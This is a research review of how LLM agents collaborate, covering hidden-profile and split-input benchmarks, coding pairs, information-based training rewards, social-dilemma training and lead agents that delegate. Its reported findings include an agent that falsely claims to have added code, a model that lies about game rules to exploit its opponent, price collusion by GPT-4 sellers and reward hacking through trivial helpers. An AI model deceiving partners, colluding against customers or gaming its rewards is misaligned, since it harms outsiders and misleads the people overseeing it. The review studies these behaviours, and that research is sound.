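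Both models nearly always drew the right conclusion once the facts had been shared, so the difficulty was getting agents to share them. In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then sums up the evidence and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, raising accuracy to only 46.7% on the three of these tasks where Li and colleagues tried it. The standard prompt asked for messages of just one or two sentences, which probably discouraged agents from sharing facts that seemed unimportant.

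Larger teams did worse, with discussion adding 34.8 points for three agents and 0.6 for seven. But the decline wasn't smooth, since teams of six gained more than teams of five, and each team size had its own tasks, often only five. HiddenBench also deliberately makes the shared facts point to the wrong answer. The 30.1% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fail on ordinary work, where the shared facts usually point in roughly the right direction.

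### Splitting the input to a computation

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the input to each of 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. The tasks have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number overall. In the middle level, agents mainly need data from their neighbours, as when computing running totals along a list. In the hardest, which includes sorting, any agent may need data from any other. Every agent has to submit an answer, and the score is the share of agents that get it right.

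For comparison, a single agent received the complete input. The table shows the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, in percent.

| Number of parts | Easiest: one agent | Easiest: team | Middle: one agent | Middle: team | Hardest: one agent | Hardest: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
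| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The total input grows with the number of parts, so the single agent also gets worse. The team never overtook it, even when the single agent was failing four times out of five. A team should have its best chance when the input is large, because each member still handles only a small portion.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 62.0% on the easiest tasks but 88.0% when near misses also counted. However, an agent could also get close to the right number without hearing from a few of its partners. Liu and colleagues also reviewed about 300 runs, half of them successful. The most common fault, found in 112 runs, was that an agent submitted its answer before it had gathered enough information. One such agent had contacted only 28 of 100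 agents. In 90 runs the agents ended with different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Many runs had more than one of these faults. Only the miscalculations clearly fit the conclusion that agents fail to combine the information they exchange.

### Two views of one puzzle

*The Collaboration Tax* separates the difficulty of combining partial information from the difficulty of doing so with a partner. Each of its 32 tasks divides a puzzle into two incomplete views. They include spatial tasks, mostly mazes; relational tasks, such as family trees; and constraint tasks, such as seating plans and timetables. Eleven models attempted each task under three conditions: one agent with the complete puzzle, one agent with both partial views, and a pair of agents with one view each.

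| Average score, out of 100 | Complete puzzle | One agent, both views | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 74.8 | 69.9 | 42.6 |
| Relational | 89.7 | 86.9 | 69.7 |
| Constraint | 86.7 | 84.1 | 73.8 |

A single agent merges the two views with little loss. Most of the total loss, 80 to 86%, occurs when two agents have to merge them by talking. The single agent in the middle column reads exactly the same material as the pair, which makes it a better control than the ones in HiddenBench and Silo-Bench.

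*The Collaboration Tax* traces the failures to four faults: stating things that neither view contains, not asking the partner, not combining the two views, and accepting an answer without rechecking it. In one maze, an agent wrote out a combined map with a wall at a certain square. It then proposed a route through that square, described the square as open, and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

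Adding four instructions, each aimed at one of the faults, recovered about 38% of the loss. They told agents to cite the source of every claim, to ask a specific question early, to list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and to have the partner redo the work before finishing. The gain was 7.9 points in the main results but 3.7 points across 31 of the tasks in an appendix, so the 38% may be too high. The instructions shortened the conversations from 18.2 turns to 15.9 but made each message longer.

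Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5 scored 99.4 with the complete puzzle and 93.2 when the puzzle was split between two agents, while the weakest models lost about half their score. This seems at odds with HiddenBench, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than it did with all the facts. The reasoning setting may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the agents in *The Collaboration Tax* know that each has only part of the puzzle, so they have an obvious reason to ask for the rest.

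Most of these scores come from models that are now well behind the best. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a hidden-profile task and three other classic experiments. One of these experiments divides production, rather than facts, between the agents. Each agent makes one shape cheaply but receives orders only for other shapes, so it has to trade. In the standard version, a third of the agents running on GPT-5.5 filled all their orders, as did a third of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the agents running on the open-weight models Llama-4 and Qwen3.6 did. Newer models evidently do better at this, but they are far from reliable.

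### When one agent could hold all the facts

In these comparisons, a single agent with all the facts nearly always beats the team. *The Collaboration Tax* reports two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which the pair did slightly better than the single agent on the constraint tasks. A team that does well with divided facts has overcome a handicap the experimenter imposed, which does not prove that a team would help when one agent could read everything. The result matters more where the division already exists, as when different specialists or computers hold the evidence.

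Agents may not need much joint reasoning to succeed when facts are divided between them. They nearly solved HiddenBench by including every fact they had in the first message, and a short program could share facts that way.

Babu and colleagues built Consilience, a system that controls a HiddenBench-style discussion. After each message, the agents report how likely they think each option is, and the controller checks for patterns such as disagreement, repetition and early agreement based on little evidence. It may then ask the agent that disagrees most to explain itself, or ask the one that has spoken least for a new fact. Across 12 models, Consilience improved on fixed and unstructured discussions, and in some cases it beat a baseline in which every agent saw all the evidence.

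That extra gain can't come from pooling facts, because the baseline already had them all. It more likely comes from additional computation. To check a proposed step, Consilience tries every available step, generates the resulting message, and has all the agents update their beliefs. Babu and colleagues' statistical guarantee covers how close the chosen step comes to the best one by the controller's own score, but not whether the answer is right.

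### Two coders, one codebase

Dividing the work raises a different problem, since each part may work on its own but not fit with the others. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) assigned two coding agents different features of the same program. Each agent saw only its own feature's description and worked on a separate copy of the code, but the two could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and the researchers checked that all the features in a set can work together.

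When two GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each built one of two features, they succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. The pairs had enough computing, since each agent could take up to 100 actions.

Removing the message channel made no significant difference to the pair's success, although messages did reduce the number of merge conflicts, where both agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. So the agents managed to agree on who would edit which lines, but they were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines neatly but never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

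Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes:

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents failed to exchange something they needed, for example because a question went unanswered | 26% |

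In a typical broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agent's partner couldn't have known, because neither agent could see the other's copy. Human programmers would normally look at each other's changes, so CooperBench tests cooperation under an unusually strict limit on what agents can see. A tool that let the agents read each other's code might remove many of these failures without making the agents better at cooperating.

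On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds a feature, some decline is unavoidable because more parts have to work. Assuming the parts succeed independently and are equally likely to work, a 68.6% success rate for two parts means each works about 83% of the time. At that rate, three parts would all work 57% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time. The observed drop is steeper.

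*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Stanford HAI's account of the study, describes an agent that warned its partner that a planned edit would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway, including the first agent's part. The researchers think that better prompts won't solve this and that models need training that rewards coordination. Khatua and colleagues had already found that improving the prompts helped only slightly.

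### Putting a value on a fact

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents with CoSIR, a method that rewards an agent for telling its partners something that helps them find the right answer. A fact's value is hard to measure in open conversation, so they train on an artificial task where a program can calculate it.

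The task is to choose the best of four options. A table rates each option as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1) on five attributes, such as safety, and the option with the highest total is the right answer. The program discards tables with a tie for first place. Two to four agents each receive some of the ratings and discuss them for several rounds. In nearly half of the games, the shared ratings favour a wrong option, as in a hidden profile.

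An evaluator calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows, by treating all complete tables that fit the agent's information as equally likely. In a simpler case, two options are level so far and each has one missing rating. There are nine ways to fill in the two ratings, three of which produce a tie. Excluding ties, each option wins in three of the remaining six, so each has a probability of 1/2. If an agent then learns that the first option's missing rating is +1, that option's probability rises to 1, because the second option can at best tie.

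Team surprisal measures how far the agents are from the right answer:

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(right option | what agent i knows)

An agent that gives the right option a probability of 1/4 adds two bits to the total, one that gives it 1/2 adds one bit, and one that is certain of it adds nothing. A message's value is how much it lowers the total.

In Chen and colleagues' example, only Agent 1 knows that Option A's safety rating is +1. Until Agent 1 mentions it, the right option has a probability of only 1/4 given what Agents 2 and 3 each know. Hearing the rating doubles this to 1/2. Surprisal falls from two bits to one for each of the two listeners, so the message has a total value of two bits. During training, a listener misses an ordinary message 30% of the time, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7. It also subtracts 0.01 for reading the statement, which leaves a reward of 1.39. If everyone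 already knew the rating, the reward for repeating it would be −0.01.

### Rewards for asking, using and not inventing

A question supplies no facts by itself, so the program calculates how much a truthful answer from the agent with the missing rating would lower the surprisal of every agent except the one answering. In the example above, Agent 2 would earn two bits for asking for Option A's safety rating, the maximum for a question. The reward is smaller if the agent that knows the rating may not get another turn, or if the asker has already heard a report of it. The asker gets the reward immediately, whether or not a reply comes. An agent loses 0.10 each time it speaks without answering a pending question that it can answer.

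To check whether agents use what they hear, the program also collects private answers. An agent names its choice and gives its total for every option, counting unknown ratings as zero. The reward is

probability that the chosen option is best, given what the agent knows + share of totals that are right.

An agent that picks an option that has a probability of 0.5 and gets three of the four totals right earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. It can earn this even if the option turns out to be wrong, as long as the evidence supported it.

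These rewards alone would encourage an agent to invent ratings, because a lucky invention can also push its partners toward the right option. A statement can therefore earn a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had grounds for it, either in its own briefing or in a report from another agent. A correct guess earns nothing, and an invented rating carries an extra penalty of 0.04. An agent that accurately passes on another agent's false report loses only the reading cost. A true statement can also mislead the others for a while, for example if the speaker mentions the best option's one poor rating first, so the speaker loses at most 0.01 for it.

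The same model plays every agent. At each turn it writes 16 possible messages, and the program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the conversation. *Stronger-MAS* also compares several responses to one prompt but continues from the best. CoSIR divides credit more finely, by assigning each statement's reward to the words that made the statement and each question's reward to the question. The base models rarely ask useful questions, so Chen and colleagues add a few written examples.

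### Seven unseen tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the rating game and tested them on seven other tasks. Three of these tasks are versions of HiddenBench, Silo-Bench and the tasks from *The Collaboration Tax*. In SplitQA, which they built, two agents each hold one of the two paragraphs needed to answer a question, and two others hold irrelevant text. The Einstein Puzzles also divide information between agents. As a control, they trained the same models in the same game but rewarded only the team's final result. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-8B over four runs.

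| Task | Untrained | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Silo-Bench | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Sum, out of 700 | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |

The other two models followed the same pattern. Qwen3-4B's sum was 333.2 untrained, 334.9 with the final-result reward and 357.9 with CoSIR. Gemma-3-4B's sums were 208.0, 211.1 and 235.9. CoSIR also had a higher sum than two prompting methods that make two or three model calls per turn. In one, agents first write down what their partners believe, and in the other, they draft, review and revise each message.

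Summing the gains across tasks makes the effect look bigger than it is. For Qwen3-8B, CoSIR gained an average of 4.5 points per task over the untrained model and 3.0 over training with the final-result reward. Several of the differences on individual tasks are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain is on HiddenBench, whose structure is closest to the training game. Two of the seven tasks don't involve a team of models. MathChat pairs one model with a program that runs its code, and BenchForm tests whether a model gives in to wrong answers from supposed peers. These two tasks account for about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's total gain.

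Still, it is striking that training on a game about adding up ratings helped with ordinary text, and that CoSIR had the highest sum for all three models. The final-result control makes it unlikely that practice in the game explains all of the improvement. But the control doesn't show which of CoSIR's rewards mattered, because CoSIR adds rewards for telling, asking and using facts together. CoSIR also scores every candidate message, while the control scores only whole conversations, so CoSIR's feedback is more frequent as well as better targeted.

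These scores also don't show how much of the gain came from better communication and how much from better use of evidence, which is partly an individual skill. Scores on tests of school maths, general knowledge and instruction-following moved by less than one point, so the models didn't become more capable in general. A more direct check would be to test a single agent that has all the facts, as in the original HiddenBench, before and after training, but the comparison of methods does not include one.

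### What changed in the conversations

After training, agents shared more of what they knew. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. The share of facts in the first message rose from 61.1% to 69.0%, and the share of messages that responded to something a partner had said rose from 59.4% to 65.8%. On Silo-Bench, 65.4% of agents listed all their data, up from 55.3%, and fewer messages gave only a result that partners could not check.

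One example shows why listing the data helps. Four agents had four words each and had to count how often "delta" appeared among all 16, which was five times. In the untrained team, one agent miscounted its own words, nobody listed any words, and all four agents answered 18. In the trained team, an agent with two deltas reported none, but it then listed its words, a partner spotted the error, and the whole team answered five. The miscount would have gone uncorrected if the agent had sent only its total.

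Chen and colleagues also pooled the three models' conversations from three of the tasks and had GPT-5 mini check them against MAST, a standard list of team failures. The improvements were modest, and some problems did not improve.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Untrained | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a partner's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Going ahead without a needed clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
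| Checking the answer poorly or not at all | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Repeating steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Not knowing when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| Stopping too early | 6.8% | 8.8% |

Disclosure rose on HiddenBench, but withholding did not change. The disclosure figure counts private facts by matching words, while the withholding figure is a model's judgment of a whole conversation, so a team could disclose several more facts and still be judged to withhold information if it left out one that mattered. The training penalized repetition by only 0.01 per statement, and the agents did not learn to avoid it. They also had little chance to learn when to stop, because the program fixed the number of rounds in each training game without telling them the number.

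## Training in games with conflicting interests and new partners

Most of the agents described so far share a goal with their teammates. When each agent has its own goal, it may gain by not cooperating, so training has to make cooperation worthwhile. A separate question is whether an agent that has learned to cooperate with one partner can also cooperate with another.

### Why separate rewards lead to defection

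In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

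| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, an agent always earns more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. But over ten rounds, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 each, while two that always defect earn 10 each.

Repeating the game makes cooperation worthwhile if the partner reciprocates. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Over ten rounds with this partner, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14, while an agent that always cooperates earns 30.

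An agent in training may not have such a partner. Suppose its partner cooperates with probability p, whatever happened before. Cooperating then earns 3p per round on average, and defecting earns 1 + 4p, which is always more. At p = 0.8, cooperating earns 2.4 and defecting earns 4.2, so the training program makes defection more likely. The partner's training does the same, and p falls. At p = 0.2, cooperating earns 0.6 and defecting earns 1.8. Both agents now earn less than they did at the start, but defecting is still the better reply, so this continues until both earn 1. The training program computes each update as if the partner were a fixed part of the environment, even though defecting now trains the partner to defect later.

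Piche and colleagues observed this drift in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played against copies of themselves, each copy was rewarded for its own payoff, and the prompts called the two moves A and B to disguise the game. All the models started above the mutual-defection payoff and fell toward it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two separate copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on similar payoffs, with 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Both copies ended up earning 1.00 per round.

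### Rewarding the joint result

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs. In the table above, the sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 1 to the sum if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, so it is the best move either way. But the agent also learns to cooperate with a partner that takes advantage of it.

Piche and colleagues tested this in Trust-and-Split, a ten-round game in which two agents divide ten coins per round. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The best joint strategy is to reveal the hands honestly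 and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each agent 50 per round on average.

Agents rewarded for their own payoff learned to ask for all ten coins every time, usually after telling the truth about their hands. Agents rewarded for the combined payoff learned the cooperative strategy almost perfectly, but they played it less well when paired with the selfish agents.

| Pair | Average payoff per round |
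|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 27.5 each |
| Two agents rewarded for the sum | 49.9 each |
| One of each | 17.5 for the cooperator, 50.6 for the selfish agent |

The selfish agent earned barely more than it would have by cooperating, but its partner lost about two-thirds of its income. The cooperator could have averaged 25 by asking for all ten coins whenever it held the winning hand, because the game would then have split them evenly. Since it averaged only 17.5, it must have asked for fewer than ten in some rounds where it valued the coins more.

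Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same weakness when they rewarded one of two learning agents with the sum of both payoffs. That agent settled into cooperating while its partner defected.

### Moral rewards

A moral reward can depend on the partner's behaviour. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) compared several rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent rewarded for its own payoff learned to defect. An agent given a utilitarian reward, again the sum of the payoffs, cooperated whatever its opponent had just done. A third agent, penalized for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated, mostly answered defection with defection. Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a selfish agent unlearn its strategy.

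The difference matters against an opponent that always defects. With Piche and colleagues' payoffs, an unconditional cooperator would earn nothing in ten rounds, while its opponent would earn 50. An agent that cooperated once and then always retaliated would earn 9, and its opponent would earn 14. The rule permits retaliation but doesn't require it, so an agent that follows the rule could still be easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies that similarly found that ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could also make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

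### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping is training that takes into account how an agent's behaviour will change what its partner learns. An early method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), accounts for the partner's next training update when computing the agent's own. Small networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the method is impractical for language models.

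Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed a cheaper method, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It replaces an agent's usual advantage on turn t with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t),

where A₁(t) and A₂(t) measure how much better than usual the agent and its partner did, and S(t) is the sum of the agent's own advantages on earlier turns, with recent turns counting more. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term and γ discounts over time. With both set to 1, the formula gives:

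| How the game has gone for the agent | Its move | A₁ | A₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well (S = +2) | Gives up some coins to its partner | −0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Badly (S = −2) | Gives up some coins to its partner | −0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| Badly (S = −2) | Punishes its partner at a small cost | −0.5 | −1 | +1.5 |

Training therefore reinforces generosity after good treatment and punishment after bad treatment. Training requires both agents' rewards, but the trained agent acts only on what it can see.

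In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues' agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected too. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 41.6 per round with copies of themselves and 26.2 against selfish agents, which earned 30.0. Their 26.2 was far better than the 17.5 that unconditional cooperators earned against selfish agents, and close to the 27.5 that selfish agents earned against each other.

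These figures average eight training runs, two of which failed and produced selfish agents. Without those two, the agents would have earned about 46 with their copies. The failed runs may also explain why the new agents seemed to mildly exploit agents trained on the sum, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1. If the agents from the failed runs behaved like the selfish agents above, both sides earned about 43 or 44 in the other six runs.

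Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to test which mattered. Without the extra term, the agents became greedy in every run. The agents normally trained partly against older versions of themselves. When they didn't, they became greedy in a version of the coin game with several kinds of item and no messages. In Trust-and-Split, payoffs stayed near 27 unless the training program compared games with the same random hands, because differences between hands hid the effect of the agents' choices.

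A fixed opponent is a fairly easy test, because a learning opponent can search for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximize only its own payoff against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen model learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. When the opponent was a frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner ended up cooperating, because that agent punished defection.

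This is good evidence of robustness against one kind of learner in two-player games, though it does not rule out a cleverer exploiter. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3, where all three runs with the same settings broke down and produced malformed text.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

A selfish agent can use the same idea. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" alongside an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its reward reflected how its early moves affected the learner's later ones. It also saw a running count of each combination of moves.

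After training, the shaper earned 3.96 per round, out of a possible 4, and the learner earned 0.10. The shaper had cooperated just enough at first to keep the learner cooperating, and then gradually stopped. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1 per round. An ordinary learner that also saw counts of past moves, but only within the current episode, gained no advantage over its partner, and both still ended at 1.00.

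Garcia Segura and colleagues then raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper guided its partner into cooperating, and the partner earned 2.86 per round instead of 1 without a shaper. In a stag hunt, where both players earn 4 if they cooperate but either can play safe alone, 90% of pairs without a shaper settled on playing safe. Pairs with a shaper cooperated and earned 3.96 each.

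Whether shaping helps or harms the partner therefore depends on the shaper's reward. Shaping also requires a partner that is still learning, so a deployed model with fixed weights can't be shaped this way, although GPT-OSS-120B's losses show that a learner can still exploit it. The opponents in Piche and colleagues' experiments were all selfish agents or ordinary learners, so the results don't show how an agent still training with Advantage Alignment would do against a shaper.

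### Private conventions

Even partners with identical interests may fail to cooperate if they have learned different habits. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, became a standard test of this. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so a good team makes each hint convey more than its literal meaning.

Suppose one player must tell another whether a hidden card is safe to play, and can say only "red" or "blue". Pair A learns that red means "play it" and pair B learns that red means "throw it away". Each code works perfectly within its own pair, but it fails completely when the two pairs swap members:

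| | Listener from pair A | Listener from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker from pair A** | 100% right | 0% right |
| **Speaker from pair B** | 0% right | 100% right |

If safe and unsafe cards are equally common, a listener from the other pair would do better to ignore the hints and guess. Cross-play means measuring how well agents do with partners they didn't train with, as in the off-diagonal cells. A good score within each pair is weak evidence of a good cross-play score. Blocking the hints wouldn't expose the problem either, because each agent really does use them to collaborate, though only with its own partner.

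*Multi-Agent Language Models* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, 2024), a thesis on language models and Hanabi, describes agents trained with different learning algorithms that settle on different strategies and do badly when paired. Agents trained on the two-player game also fail in the three-player game. The thesis proposes using language models because they might adapt to a new partner after a few examples.

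Experiments with people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, produced similar evidence. In the 2019 paper *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners than with those copies. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people.

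In Piche and colleagues' tests, an agent's copies always came from the same training run, so cooperation between copies doesn't show that agents from separate runs would cooperate. The pairings with agents trained on the sum of payoffs are better evidence, because those partners learned by a different method.

### Training with varied partners

Training with many kinds of partner should make a private code less useful. *CollabBench* (2026) tests this with simulated players whose personalities vary along five standard traits, such as openness. An anxious player might send frequent messages, while another avoids communication. The large model DeepSeek-V3.1 played these partners in Overcooked and in a household game where two agents find objects and deliver them to a given place. With varied personalities, teams needed 9.3% more steps in the household game and scored 23.1% lower in Overcooked.

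The training method rewards Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for finishing the task, for sending messages, and for being rated helpful, trustworthy and empathetic by a second model. The table gives Qwen's results as the first and second player.

| Model | Household game: steps (fewer is better) | Overcooked: score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 84.5 and 90.0 | 86.9 and 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 71.6 and 63.7 | 99.2 and 102.4 |
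| GPT-5.2 | 67.5 and 63.0 | 135.2 and 137.1 |

The model trained only as the first player, so its improvement as the second player suggests that it did not just memorize one position. But the simulated partners were not very new, since the household training used slight variations of the 15 personalities in the test. The Overcooked training also used all five of the test's kitchens.

Two simpler versions of the training both made the agent much more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. One version replaced the varied partners with ordinary self-play, and the other rewarded only finishing the task. A higher score in these games can therefore come entirely from better individual play.

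A small study with 15 people had similar results. They finished the household task in significantly fewer steps with either the fully trained model or the version rewarded only for finishing than with the untrained model. They rated the fully trained model much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy than the version rewarded only for finishing, which they described as efficient but cold. The extra rewards made the agent a more pleasant partner, but there is little evidence that its messages made the work faster. The study is still better evidence of adapting to new partners than the simulated tests, because none of the 15 people had taken part in training.

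### One trained agent among strangers

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, placed one trained agent in a team of unfamiliar agents. Two teams of five played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each other. The members of each team argued in turn and then voted on the team's move. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2, so it learned by imitation rather than from rewards. Adding the trained agent to four unmodified Qwen agents raised the share of rounds in which the team cooperated from 24.8% to 62.2%.

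When the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated in only 38% of rounds, so much of the effect depended on its arguments. An agent fine-tuned on general reasoning problems also raised the rate, to 41%, so some of the gain may not come from learning to cooperate. Teams of five such agents cooperated in only 31% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for teams of five cooperative agents.

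The trained agent also raised cooperation in teams of Llama and Mistral models. Neither model took part in training, so both were new partners. Cooperation rose from 62–70% to 90–94% in Llama teams, depending on how the prompts described the game, and from 36–46% to 52–79% in Mistral teams, with large differences between runs.

It is less clear how such a team would fare against an opponent that exploits it. Hsing and colleagues removed arguments for retaliation from the training data and kept those that favoured cooperation whatever the other team did. A team that always cooperated with a constant defector would lose 150 points over the game, twice as many as if it also defected. But they measured success by how often the team cooperates and by both teams' total payoff. Both measures would improve if the team let itself be exploited, because the other team would gain the points it lost.

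Persuasion can also reduce cooperation. An agent that Hsing and colleagues trained on arguments for defecting lowered a Llama team's cooperation rate from 62% to 13%.

### From games to other tasks

Skills learned in games can carry over to other tasks, but the gains may be in individual ability rather than collaboration. SPIRAL, which trained one model by self-play on zero-sum games, improved the model's scores on maths and general reasoning tests. The model takes these tests alone, so the higher scores aren't evidence of collaboration. *MARS* (2025) trained a model by self-play on both competitive and cooperative games. The model did better in games it hadn't seen and raised the scores of existing multi-agent systems on reasoning problems. Better individual reasoning could also explain the multi-agent gain, unless the same model improved less when working alone.

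In *Pedagogical Games*, moral training that used only numerical games, with no moral language, reduced a model's harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, where several players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and not after two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

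### When cooperation harms outsiders

The scores in all these games include only the players' payoffs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in prompt wording affected how high the prices went.

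These agents had no special training, but their case shows a problem with the remedies above. For two sellers, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting the rival is defection. Rewarding their joint profit would therefore favour high prices, and a method that teaches agents to punish defection could teach them to punish price cuts. Customers would pay more, and neither seller's reward would include that cost.

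## Training a lead agent to delegate, and large teams in use

In the systems described so far, researchers decided how many agents a team had and what each one did. A lead agent can make these decisions instead. It splits the task, starts a helper for each part and combines what the helpers send back.

Zhang considers Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of a lead agent trained to delegate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in January 2026. According to the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 helpers over 1,500 coordinated steps. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes two tools, one that creates a helper with a name and written instructions and one that gives it a task. Each helper works in its own context (the text it can see) and returns a single message when it finishes.

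### Why the helpers' weights stay fixed

The Kimi Team trains only the lead agent. The helpers run on a saved copy of the model from an earlier stage of training, and their weights don't change. The training program treats a helper's report as something the lead agent observes, like a search result.

One reason to keep the helpers fixed while training the lead agent is credit assignment, since the final result doesn't show which helpers did good work. The other is stability, since a lead agent can more easily learn to use helpers that stay the same. The drawback is that the helpers can't learn to write reports that suit the lead agent.

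### Rewarding parallel work without paying for idle helpers

A lead agent in training may settle into doing everything itself, one step after another. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. The reward therefore has two temporary bonuses:

reward = quality of the result + λ₁ × helpers started + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished

The first bonus encourages the lead agent to try working in parallel. Alone, it would also encourage spurious parallelism, which means starting many helpers without dividing the task usefully. The second bonus counters this by rewarding subtasks that the helpers complete. A lead agent could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, so the training program gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, until the reward depends only on the result.

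*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of reward hacking in agents trained to start copies of themselves, which can start further copies. When an agent got a bonus for each helper that succeeded, it launched many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. Training stayed stable when the bonus depended on the share of helpers that succeeded, but that version still has a small loophole. With a bonus weight of 0.4, an agent that solves its task can raise its reward from 1 to 1.4 by also starting a single trivial helper. Gandhi and colleagues set the bonus to zero in two of their three main experiments.

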